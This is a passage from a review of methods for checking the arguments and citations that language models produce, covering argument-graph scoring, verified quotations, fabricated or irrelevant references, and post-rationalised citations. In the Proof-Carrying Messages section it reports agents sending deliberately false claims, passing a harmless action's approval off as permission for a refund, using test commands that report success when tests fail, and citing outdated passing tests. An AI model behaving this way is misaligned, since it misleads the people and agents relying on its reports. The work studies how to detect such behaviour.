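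ARGORA also has a last step that can overrule the graph. A model reads the discussion without seeing the scores and rates its confidence in each answer. If the ratings clearly favor a different answer from the graph's, the program looks for a single deletion from the graph that would make that answer win, and may adopt it. In the main tests, this step changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. It is awkward for an auditor because the program can disregard an argument that no one has found fault with.

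### Comparing arguments in pairs

Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, change how arguments get their scores. Their system, Adaptive Reasoning Trees, has a judge model compare every supporter with every attacker and pick the more persuasive of the two. It fits a strength θ to each argument so that the chance of argument a beating argument b is

P(a beats b) = θₐ / (θₐ + θ_b)

The program averages this strength with the judge's separate score for the argument, then applies a formula like DF-QuAD. The method uses comparisons because picking the stronger of two arguments may be easier for a model than scoring one alone.

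In a published example, a supporting argument and an attacking argument start with equal scores and end at 0.7 and 0.4, which raises the claim's score from 0.5 to 0.8 and corrects the verdict. But the published formula gives only 0.65 for those scores, so either the example leaves out a step or one of its numbers is wrong. The verdict is "true" in both cases, but a reader can find the discrepancy with simple arithmetic, which would be impossible with a verdict in prose.

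### Accuracy against ordinary prompting

ArgLLM did about as well as ordinary prompting when the model estimated the claim's starting score, and usually did worse when that score was neutral. On medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time whether it answered directly or reasoned step by step. ArgLLM with one argument on each side was right 83% of the time with an estimated starting score and 74% with a neutral one.

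Jin and colleagues tested ARGORA with three GPT-4o-mini experts. The table compares its accuracy with a single direct answer and with a majority vote of three answers that used a similar reasoning prompt:

| Questions | Direct answer | Vote of three | ARGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed knowledge | 60.4% | 61.8% | 63.6% |
| Medicine | 79.6% | 81.2% | 81.6% |
| Common misconceptions | 79.2% | 82.4% | 88.2% |
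| Graduate science | 39.4% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Murder mysteries | 61.2% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| Locating objects | 52.3% | 51.1% | 52.3% |
| Assigning teams | 53.6% | 53.2% | 56.4% |

The gain on misconceptions is substantial, but several of the other gains amount to a few questions. A vote of three direct answers scored 82.2% on medicine, slightly better than ARGORA. Jin and colleagues say the votes use as much computation as ARGORA, but only the number of experts is the same. ARGORA's experts also write and criticize further arguments, and a model scores each one, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

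The results for Adaptive Reasoning Trees look better than they are. Small models wrote the arguments in most of the tests, and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B judged them. This often beat asking the small model directly. But asking the judge directly would have worked better still:

| Claims | Llama 3.3 70B, direct | Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | Llama 3.3 70B with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 76.0% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
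| General reasoning | 81.0% | 82.4% | 75.8% |
| Common misconceptions | 81.6% | 83.6% | 79.4% |

The pairwise comparisons seem to improve on ArgLLM's scores. With the same 70B judge and one argument on each side, the tree beat ArgLLM in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset.

Han and colleagues ran a more recent test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of real debates and discussions. ArgLLM scored 65.7%, below the 74.4% for direct answers. Their version scored 78.4%. It writes arguments from the viewpoints of the actual speakers, scores each argument separately from its link, and takes the starting score from a second model built for making decisions. The second model alone scored 77.0%, so the graph added only 1.4 points. When the second model was confident, the graph corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33.

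Given the same arguments, links and scores, a language model chose the right outcome 75.1% of the time, about three percentage points less than the fixed formula. At least in this test, making the last step repeatable did not reduce accuracy.

### Open arithmetic, unexplained scores

The arithmetic is transparent, but all its inputs still come from a model. A reader can confirm that 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 produce 0.65 without learning why 0.8 is the right score for the first argument, or whether its ground was true.

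The starting score is explained even less, since no argument supports it. In ArgLLM's main illustration, the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works has a supporting argument scored 0.85 and an attacking argument scored 0.70, and its final score is 0.75. Under the formula, the claim must have started at about 0.71. From a neutral start, it would have reached only 0.575. Most of the apparent confidence therefore came from the model's initial opinion rather than the two arguments. The GPT-4o results suggest that this opinion also accounts for much of the accuracy.

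Changing only the scores can change many verdicts. In the 2026 system by Freedman and colleagues, Qwen3-8B wrote one fixed set of arguments for 750 claims. Accuracy was 58.5% with the model's own scores and 67.7% with scores from a trained model, compared with 63.5% for direct answers. But the trained model's scores agreed less well with an expected ranking of arguments by quality. Their agreement was 0.71, compared with 0.88 for Qwen3-8B's own scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. Further training on ranking and consistency raised agreement to 0.92 but lowered accuracy to 58.4%. Scores that produce correct verdicts therefore do not necessarily describe the arguments well.

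The same study measured how much scores vary when an argument is reworded. The model's own scores had a variance of 0.013, or a standard deviation of about 0.11. After the correction in the server example, the remaining supporter scored 0.5 and the attacker 0.6. The gap is only 0.1, so rewording the supporter could reverse the verdict.

Models also tend to score arguments too generously, and Jin and colleagues found that they often gave 0.8 or more regardless of quality. When three supporters and three attackers each score 0.9, they combine to 0.999 on each side, so removing one supporter lowers the claim's score only from 0.5 to 0.4955. ARGORA therefore tells the model to treat 0.5 as the score for an adequate argument.

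More elaborate scoring methods haven't solved the problem. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) compared asking the model directly for a score with three methods that measure how much its repeated answers vary. Asking directly was best, or not significantly worse than the best, in all 36 set-ups. In one set-up, accuracy was 65.6% with direct scores and 46.6% with another method. They used small models and ran each test once.

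The usual reply to the objection is that a user can contest a single score or argument without accepting or rejecting the whole answer. In one case, ArgLLM wrongly labelled a claim false because of an attacker with a score of 0.9. A user who noticed the attacker's faulty reasoning could lower the score to 0.5, which would change the verdict to true. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a working tool for this. Users can move a slider to change a score, add supporters and attackers, or upload documents for the model to draw on, and the program recalculates the verdict.

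Freedman and colleagues prove that with DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument for the claim never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising the score of an argument against the claim never increases that strength. Telling a chatbot that it is wrong carries no such guarantee. With DF-QuAD, however, a change may have no effect. For example, if one supporting argument has a strength of 1, support is already at its maximum, and the user can delete all the other supporting arguments without changing the result. Another formula, quadratic energy, satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee.

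The proof also covers only the direction of the change, and a mistaken user can turn a right verdict into a wrong one as easily as correct a wrong one. If the technician lowers a score from 0.8 to 0.1, the next reader needs to see both numbers and the clock reading that justified the change.

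## Whether the cited ground exists, supports the claim and is true

A formula can combine the scores of several arguments, but it can't show that the ground behind one of them is bad. Someone has to look up the ground, check whether it supports the claim and establish whether it is true. In the server example, the technician found the error only by checking the clock.

### Matching quotations

A quotation is the easiest ground to look up, because a program can search the source for the same words. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used this kind of search in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where two models argued for opposite answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The judge, a person or another model, couldn't read the story. The debaters put their quotations in tags, and a program searched the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation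 and capitalization. It marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and the judge had instructions to trust only the verified ones.

A GPT-4-Turbo judge chose the right answer less often when the debaters could argue but not quote, because the debater on the wrong side could lie more easily. The judge did best when it saw only quotations, without arguments. Most of GPT-4-Turbo's quotations as a debater passed the matching check, while weaker models invented more of theirs.

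Exact matching can accept a misquotation and reject an honest quotation. If a story contains the words "No, one survived", the quotation "No one survived" will pass because the match ignores the comma. An honest quotation that leaves out a few words in the middle will fail. The program also did not check quotations outside the tags, and model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite their instructions.

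A genuine quotation can also mislead. Khan and colleagues recommend these long stories for debate experiments partly because a debater can find real sentences that make a wrong answer look right. With verified quotations available, model judges were right 76% of the time and people 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who saw only the question and the two answers. When people chose wrongly after a debate, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotations.

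### Resolving links and identifiers

If the ground is a web page or a published paper, a program can test whether its address or identifier leads anywhere. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) did this in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* for web addresses cited by ten commercial models and research agents. Their program requested each page and counted most error codes and failed connections as dead links, but not the code that websites often use to block automated visitors.

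The program then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had existed and later disappeared. If it had none, Rao and colleagues classed the address as fabricated. In this audit, from April 2026, 3% to 13% of each system's addresses were fabricated by that definition, and 5% to 18% were dead for either reason. The table shows five of the ten systems:

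| System | Addresses | Page has disappeared | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, research agent | 11,309 | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 0.0% | 8.8% |

The counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269 addresses, although the abstract gives 53,090.

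A system that cites many vanished pages (dead addresses with archived copies) has probably searched the web, but with an outdated index. The archive had no copy of any dead address that GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models cited. This suggests that the models didn't take those addresses from search results, but Rao and colleagues couldn't inspect the systems to confirm it.

The paper's fabrication rates can be too high, so they aren't quite the conservative lower bounds it describes. The method counts a real page's address as fabricated if the page disappeared before the archive saved it, as a footnote acknowledges. The rates can also be too low, because some websites answer a request for a nonexistent page with an ordinary page instead of an error code.

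Dead links are fairly easy to remove. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that runs these checks and let them correct their citations, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the addresses, mostly because of blocked requests, paywalls and timeouts. Of 600 of these checked with a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

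A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, kept returning addresses that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. Even a model that replaces every dead link may replace some with live pages unrelated to the claim, and Rao and colleagues didn't test for that.

### Why the rates differ so much

Published rates of fabricated references range from below 1% to 95%, and much of the difference depends on whether the model can search. Rao and colleagues mention a 2026 benchmark, GhostCite, in which 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of their references. They note that nearly all such studies had models write references from memory. A model that copies an address from a search result has much less opportunity to invent one.

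The share of dead links also varied by subject. In a second test by Rao and colleagues, with 168,021 web addresses from three newer models, it was 5.4% for questions about business and 11.4% for questions about theology.

How links are checked can matter just as much. In the same test, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations led to Reddit, which limits automated requests. Rao and colleagues checked some of these links by hand, counted them all as live, and reported that 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links were dead. Counting the Reddit links as dead would have raised the figure to 26.7%.

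Even the ranking of models can change between experiments. In this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher rate of dead links than GPT-5.1 (9.4% against 8.5%). In the experiment with the correction tool, which used a different classification and a sample of the questions, its rate before correction was much lower than GPT-5.1's (4.9% against 16.0%).

### The rate that fell from 17% to 0.14%

Nearly all the citations that a faulty checking program reports as fabricated can be real. In January 2026, İlter reported that a program could not find the cited work for 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models. In November, İlter withdrew that figure in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) and replaced it with 0.14%.

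The first program extracted the references from PDF files. When the space after an identifier disappeared during extraction, the program looked up the identifier and the next word as one string, failed to find it, and marked it as invented. It also treated pieces of tables and captions as references, and it extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

For the second audit, İlter read the reference lists from the authors' original source files. The new program also separated references it had looked for and not found from those it could not check. İlter then reviewed 326 doubtful cases and found 13 fabrications among 9,012 checkable references.

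The first program had flagged 939 citations, but none of the 13 fabrications was among them. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the program had extracted nothing. Of the citations it flagged, 652 led to the cited work and 208 matched nothing in the papers' reference lists.

Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One gave the correct preprint number for a real paper, Self-Refine, but invented the authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A program that only resolves the number will accept it. Checking titles and authors wasn't enough either, because eight of the 13 looked like slightly misquoted titles and an automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine chimeras. İlter found the other seven by reading the entries.

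The new figure is also uncertain, though much less so. İlter made the final judgements with help from an AI assistant and without a second reviewer. He judged 280 of the 326 doubtful references without searching for them individually. Four more references remain unresolved, and the rate would be 0.19% if all four were fabricated.

The fabrication rate also doesn't measure how often language models fabricate references, because people published these surveys and nobody knows how much of each reference list a model wrote. Eleven of the 13 fabrications came from two papers.

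### Real papers that don't support the claim

Someone has to read a source to find out whether it supports a claim. In *OpenBioRQ*, a benchmark of open biomedical questions, Jeong (2026) checked 4,863 citations for whether the source existed and whether it supported the claim. Three models with downloadable weights had produced the citations while using tools that search medical databases. Only about 35 of the identifiers (0.7%) led to nothing. Jeong's first pass had found more than ten times as many because the program counted a paper as missing when a database refused a lookup that came too soon after the last one.

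Citations to real but irrelevant papers were a much larger problem. In one answer, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine had remained about 91% effective. The figure was roughly right, and the model named the right trial in its text, but the article it cited was a study of eye disease that contained nothing about vaccines.

To measure how often this happened, Jeong had GLM-5.1 read each claim beside the title and abstract of the cited paper and decide whether the paper supported it fully, partly or not at all. Claude Opus 4.7 then repeated the work. The table shows the share of real citations that each judge put in the "not at all" group:

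| Model that wrote the citations | Real citations | Judge: GLM-5.1 | Judge: Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The first judge counted about 740 citations that led to the wrong paper, around 20 times as many as led nowhere. GLM-5.1 judged its own citations along with the others and rated its own the worst, so it doesn't seem to have favoured them.

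In a sample of 118 citations, the two model judges agreed with a kappa of 0.755, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much less with people, with kappas of 0.29 and 0.51, and the people flagged fewer citations. The people weren't medical experts and may have missed errors, but two models can also make the same mistake. Jeong treats 15.9% as an estimate that depends on the judge until experts have checked it. Using full papers instead of abstracts hardly changed the result, which was 16.1% of 149 citations.

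How partial support is counted affects the failure rate more than the choice of judge does. Jeong's breakdown by model puts 46.7% of the real citations in the "partly" group, while the paper's text gives 28.1%. With either figure, counting partial support as a failure would more than double the rate.

The judge also needs to know exactly which claim a citation belongs to. In ordinary prose, a program has to infer this. Jeong's program at first got it wrong for about 11% of the citations and gave the judge fragments of a reference list instead of a claim. The judge marked these fragments as unsupported. A format that requires a named ground for each claim would have prevented this error.

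Jeong also had a model write reference answers to the questions, to help draft the marking criteria. Nearly all the citations in these answers led to real papers, but about 74% of the papers didn't support the claims they were cited for, according to two model judges. An evaluator who used these answers as a key would have rewarded the same fault in the models under test.

### Where a citation goes wrong

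In a system with several agents, a claim and its source can become separated on the way to the final report. Research systems often have a searcher that extracts or summarizes web pages, a researcher that turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator that writes the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared each agent's output with what that agent had received. For each sentence that needed a citation, they ran four tests:

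1. **Does anything in the agent's input support the sentence?** If not, the agent made it up.
2. **Does the support come from cited material?** If not, the agent relied on something without a source.
3. **Does the sentence have a citation?** If not, the agent dropped it.
4. **Do the sentence's own citations cover the support it needs?** If not, the agent kept too few of them.

They then traced each faulty sentence in the final report back through the agents until they found one whose output failed a test. The study, from August 2026, covered 20 research questions and three open-source systems. The best, Nvidia's AI-Q, backed 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation. The other two, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, backed 28.5% and 7.1%. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited its internal notes by number, and a reader outside the system can't look those up.

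In AI-Q, the agent with the fewest faults of the three caused most of the errors in the final report:

| Agent in AI-Q | Faulty sentences in its own output | Share of errors traced to it |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Searcher, when summarizing | 62.0% | 0.4% |

This is partly because much of what the other agents write never reaches the report, and partly because of the tracing method. Tracing starts at the report and stops at the first fault, so it counts a faulty sentence as the orchestrator's error even if the notes behind it were also faulty. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were missing citations, incomplete citations or reliance on uncited notes, and the rest were claims that nothing in its input supported.

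The tests were run by a model, GPT-5 mini. Hirsch and colleagues checked its labels by having two graduate students label each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, with a third settling disagreements. The model matched the students' label for 76% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. The kappa between the students was 0.71 before disagreements were settled. The model's judgements are therefore usable for comparing agents, but about one label in four is doubtful.

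The searcher's error rate was only 3.8% when it copied passages from a single page, so the orchestrator received those passages instead of the researcher's notes in a test on 50 questions. The share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information worked about equally well, at 69.6%. The standard errors are three to four points, so neither gain is certain, but the first result fits the idea that each rewrite gives an agent another chance to lose the source.

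### Real, supporting and false

A citation can pass both checks and still mislead a reader. Suppose a model writes that 17% of the citations in recent AI surveys lead nowhere and cites the January version of İlter's withdrawn paper. The paper exists and contains that figure, so a program would find it and a judge would accept it. The claim is still wrong, and the judge could discover this only by looking for a later version.

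Selective quotation can also produce a false ground. The passage is real and supports the claim, but the next sentence might withdraw or qualify it. Hirsch and colleagues compared copied passages with the whole page and found that 3.8% in AI-Q and 6.4% in MS-Agent had lost necessary context. The context was lost accidentally during extraction, but a debater could improve its chance of winning by choosing such passages deliberately.

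In a group of agents, the ground may be another agent's statement. Hirsch and colleagues describe a case in which a searcher invented a claim, and the researcher and the orchestrator then passed it on accurately. Both would pass a test against their own inputs, because the notes they received supported what they wrote. Only comparing the claim with the original web page could expose the invention.

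None of these studies measured how often a real source that supports a claim is wrong. To do that, the researchers would have had to check whether thousands of statements were true without relying on the papers and web pages that contained them.

### Proof-Carrying Messages

The truth is easier to establish when the claim concerns something an agent did on a computer, since another program can record the event. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, describes a protocol from October 2026 called Proof-Carrying Messages, which requires such records. Suppose agent A asks agent B to refund 120 dollars and says that a manager, Alice, has approved it. In most current protocols, B can check who sent the message but has only A's word for the approval. With Proof-Carrying Messages, the exchange works like this:

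1. A's actions go through a signer, a separate service that A can't control. The signer enters each one in a log that only it can write, and that nobody can alter afterwards without leaving evidence.
2. For important actions, another trusted program does the work and reports the result to the signer. If A does the work and reports the result itself, the signer marks the record as A's own word.
3. A attaches the relevant records to its claim, and the signer signs the whole message.
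4. B's software checks the signature, confirms that the records are in the log and compares them with the claim. It labels the claim "proven", "unproven" or "failed".

A claim that rests only on A's own word can never be "proven". The protocol covers just four kinds of claim: that certain tests passed, that a named person approved something, that the agent reached a certain website, and that it wrote a certain file.

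Most of the difficulty is in the third comparison of step 4, between record and claim, because a genuine record can support a false claim. An agent chooses the names of its own actions, so it could call a harmless request to read a file "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and present the approval as permission for a refund. To prevent this, the receiver needs three linked records: Alice's approval, the request she answered, and the action the request was about. Similarly, a programmer can write a test command that reports success even when the tests fail, so the protocol rejects any claim based on such a command, even if the command ran. These rules connect a type of record to a type of claim, which makes them explicit warrants in Toulmin's sense.

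Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real runs, of which 712 were lies. It rejected 626 of the lies, labelled 76 as unproven and accepted 10, or 1.4%. A receiver that used only Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which doesn't check such claims, would have accepted all 712. Ghosh also modelled a system that checks whether records are in a trusted log but has no rules for matching them to claims. That system accepted 550. Checking a message took about a thousandth of a second.

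The test behind these numbers was not fully independent, because Ghosh designed both the protocol and the list of lies. In the first run the protocol accepted 23 of 687 lies, including a request for 50 dollars backed by an approval for 5. Ghosh then corrected the rules and ran largely the same messages again. The result is good evidence that the rules stop the lies on the list, but weaker evidence that they stop others. The protocol also rejected two honest messages in which an agent had reached a website but received a "page not found" error.

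All ten accepted lies rested on outdated records. In five, a set of tests had passed, someone changed the code, the tests then failed, and the agent cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten. The records were authentic and described events that had happened, but they no longer matched the current state of the code or file.

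The sender chooses which records to disclose, so it can leave out the later failure. A receiver can refuse old records, or compare a file with the version it holds. For a later draft, Ghosh proposes requiring the sender to include every record from the cited event up to its latest action, chained together so that none can go missing.

Other weaknesses would remain. A test command can run successfully without testing anything important, because the agent may have written the settings that decide which tests run. Anyone who controls the signer, or steals its key, can produce any record they like. A signature also can't make a measurement accurate. If the 13:57 log line had been signed, agent B could have proved that the server recorded that time, but the clock would still have been ten minutes slow.

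### What each check needs from outside the model

To check that a ground exists, a program needs the source text or a reliable register of sources. It is best to save a copy when the source is cited, since pages change, disappear or block automated access. Hirsch and colleagues avoided these problems by taking the pages from the research systems' logs. A format could similarly require the agent to save the passage it cites, although whoever saves the copy must also be trustworthy.

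Someone has to read the claim and the cited passage side by side and judge from their meaning whether the passage supports the claim. A model can do this, but preferably one that doesn't make the same mistakes as the writer, and in a field such as medicine an expert should check a sample of its judgements. The possible answers should include "partly", because nearly half of Jeong's citations may only partly support their claims.

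To check whether a ground is true, an auditor needs evidence from outside it, such as a second clock, a fresh run of the tests or a later version of the paper. It isn't always obvious where to look. İlter's 17% began to look wrong when a reader asked how it fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the errors.

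## Whether the model used the ground it cites

A ground can exist, support its claim and be true even if the model reached the claim some other way. In the server example, agent B's entry would look the same whether B reasoned from F2 (the 13:57 log line) or picked F2 after reaching the claim.

### Correct and faithful citations

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) uses two definitions from Wallat and colleagues (2025). A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the claim. It is faithful if it is correct and the passage also influenced the claim. In post-rationalisation, a model reaches an answer first and then attaches a plausible source, which produces citations that are correct but not faithful.

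If B drew its conclusion from F2, the slow clock explains B's mistake, and B should reconsider once it learns the real time. But if B picked F2 to fit an answer it had already reached, the two are bound to match, and an auditor can learn almost nothing from the match about how B reached the answer. Correcting the clock then removes the ground but not B's reason for believing the claim, so B may cite another ground instead. An auditor looking for the source of the error would fix the clock and stop before finding it.

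Influence doesn't show in the text, so researchers change the sources and see what happens to the answer or the citation.

### The planting test

If a citation marks where an answer came from, adding a few words to some other passage shouldn't move it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search has supplied. The test has three steps:

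1. The model answers a question from five numbered passages and ends every sentence with one citation.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from a sentence to the end of a passage that the sentence didn't cite.
3. The model answers again, and the program checks whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.

One question was who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was unchanged.

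The table shows how often planted words moved a citation in this way. Qwen2.5-7B is an ordinary model, and the other three are search agents trained from it.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
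| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan call these attributable rates, because they subtract what would have happened without the planted words:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

In the main test, the second share is zero. The program picks only passages that the sentence didn't cite, and removing the four words restores the original text, so the model produces its original answer.

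The control matters much more in another version of the test. The program planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, then counted any citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer. Between 79% and 90% of the records contained one. Without the planted words the share was 100%, because the program had chosen passages that were already cited, so the high share with the planted words is not evidence of post-rationalisation.

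This control can't separate the effect of the planted words from the effect of editing the passage at all. Any edit may slightly change the model's answer and its citations. Where the rate without the words is zero, such changes can only raise it, just as they could only lower the 100% rate. Planting four unrelated words would separate the two effects.

A third version suggests that disturbance isn't the main cause. The program replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question, and the models cited the foreign passage for that claim in 17 of 7,625 cases. When the passage contained the planted words, the attributable rates for Qwen2.5-7B were 2.1% to 10.8%.

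Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. That is too strong, because their test measures how many citations they could move with bait, and a citation that bait can move may have been faithful before. They also mention that the model may have been clumsily following its instructions to answer from the passages, since the altered passage really does contain the claim's words. They didn't check by hand how often this explains the result. On Natural Questions, all five passages came from a single document for 37% of the questions, so the newly cited passage may sometimes have been a reasonable source anyway.

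The test does show that a few matching words are sometimes enough for the model to cite a passage. A reader who opens the passage will find those words and may be reassured by them.

### Rewarding right answers

The three search agents were trained by reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. None cited measurably more faithfully than the model they started from. R-Search did slightly worse than that model on all four question sets, though the difference was statistically clear only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 percentage points. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a small improvement.

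This isn't surprising, since an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward. However, Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages instead of letting the agents search, and an agent that chooses its own sources might cite them differently. The agents also often declined to answer (Search-R1 did so on up to 52% of the QAMPARI questions), so the claims left to test aren't a random sample.

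Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to the reward, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. The test takes little compute and needs no second model as judge. But the planted words were always at the end of a passage, so a model could learn to discount the ends of passages without becoming more faithful elsewhere.

### The substitution test

Abbas and colleagues changed the facts in the sources instead. Their program finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages. It replaces that number throughout the passages with a false one and asks the question again. A model that gives the false number took it from the passages, while one that repeats the original relied on what it had learned in training. For agent B, the test would change 13:57 in the log to a time after the update and check whether B still said that the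 errors came first.

In one case, the passages dated the first iPhone's release to 1967, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967, which was false but faithful to the passages. In another, the program changed the date of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* from 1977 to 1952. The model answered 1977 and cited three passages as its sources, so its answer was true but unfaithful.

The main results come from ASQA, a set of factual questions. B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model:

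| Model | Claims tested | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, though the differences among the three largest are less certain than the difference between the smallest and largest. Model family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama-3.1-8B relied on memory almost twice as often as a Qwen model of similar size. In the four models above 1.5B parameters, 89% to 100% of claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so the presence of a citation didn't show where a claim came from.

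These rates depend heavily on how far the false number is from the true one. When the program moved a date by only two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B fell back on memory for 4.6% of claims. The rate was 8.2% with the usual shift of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% with a shift of 120 to 200 years. The largest shifts can place a television series in the nineteenth century, and a model is right to reject such a date. Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to contradicting evidence, and regard the smallest shift as the closest to a test of provenance.

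Even with a smaller shift, the test creates a conflict between the passage and the model's memory, which ordinarily agree. A model might use both when they agree and rely on its memory when they don't, in which case the test would attribute the claim to memory alone.

A mistake in the first version of the test roughly doubled most of the rates. The program had changed the passages but not their titles, so the model could still read the correct year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". People who labelled a sample of the answers kept disagreeing with the program, which revealed the mistake. Correcting the titles lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

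In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B reported the false number but also gave the number it remembered and objected that the source looked wrong. This is the most useful response for an auditor, who learns what the passage contains and why to doubt it. The test hadn't allowed for such answers, and Abbas and colleagues counted them as coming from the passages. The smaller Qwen models almost never responded this way. A format could encourage this response by giving the model a place to record that a ground conflicts with what it remembers.

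Both tests used small open models, the largest of which has 14 billion parameters, far below the current frontier. The trend within the Qwen family suggests that larger models may rely more on memory, but neither study tested this. Planting and substitution need only the model's answers, so they could also be run on commercial models.

### Support checkers and post-rationalisation

Checking whether a passage supports a claim can't reveal post-rationalisation, because the passage supports a post-rationalised claim too. Abbas and colleagues tested this with checkers, which are small models trained to judge whether one text follows from another. They measured how often a checker gave a claim from memory a lower support score than a claim from the passages. Chance would give 0.5, and the main checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 across the six models.

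They explain the result by saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. That is a sound argument about ordinary citations, but it doesn't explain this experiment, because the checkers read altered passages that contradicted the claims from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the number in the claim. A competent checker should have noticed that a passage with 1952 doesn't support a claim about 1977.

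So the experiment mainly shows that these checkers were bad at spotting a changed number, which a better model might well catch. But when the source is unaltered, the remembered fact and the cited passage agree, so even a better model couldn't tell which one the answer came from.

### Hiding the cited passage

Another approach is to hide a step's cited passages and see whether its support disappears. Karim and colleagues have a separate verifier judge each step twice. It sees the full text once, and the other time a placeholder replaces the cited passages. Call the verifier's two probabilities that the text supports the step p₁ and p₀, and the model's stated confidence o. The method compares

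- evidence needed: D(o, p₀)
- evidence observed: D(p₁, p₀)

where D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)). D measures, in bits, how much evidence it takes to move a probability from b to a. The method flags a step if the observed evidence falls short. For example, suppose the verifier gives a step a probability of 0.1 without the passages and 0.8 with them, and the model claimed 0.9. The step needed 2.5 bits and got 2.0, so the method flags it.

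The second run contributes little when o and p₁ are both above p₀, because the formula then flags a step exactly when p₁ is below o, whatever the value of p₀. For example, a step that scores 0.85 without its passages and 0.9 with them will pass at a claimed confidence of 0.9, although the passages raised its score by only 0.05. An auditor should therefore also check the drop from p₁ to p₀.

Answers that passed the audit were right more often than those it flagged. In a reading comprehension test that used a fixed target of 0.75 instead of the model's stated confidence, 21% of 369 answers passed. Of these, 83% were right, compared with 62% of the flagged answers. Since most flagged answers were still right, a flag alone is weak evidence of an error.

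The audit hides the passage only from the verifier, not from the model that wrote the answer, so it tests whether the passage supports the answer rather than whether the model used it. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a model could produce a valid-looking record by justifying its answer after the fact.

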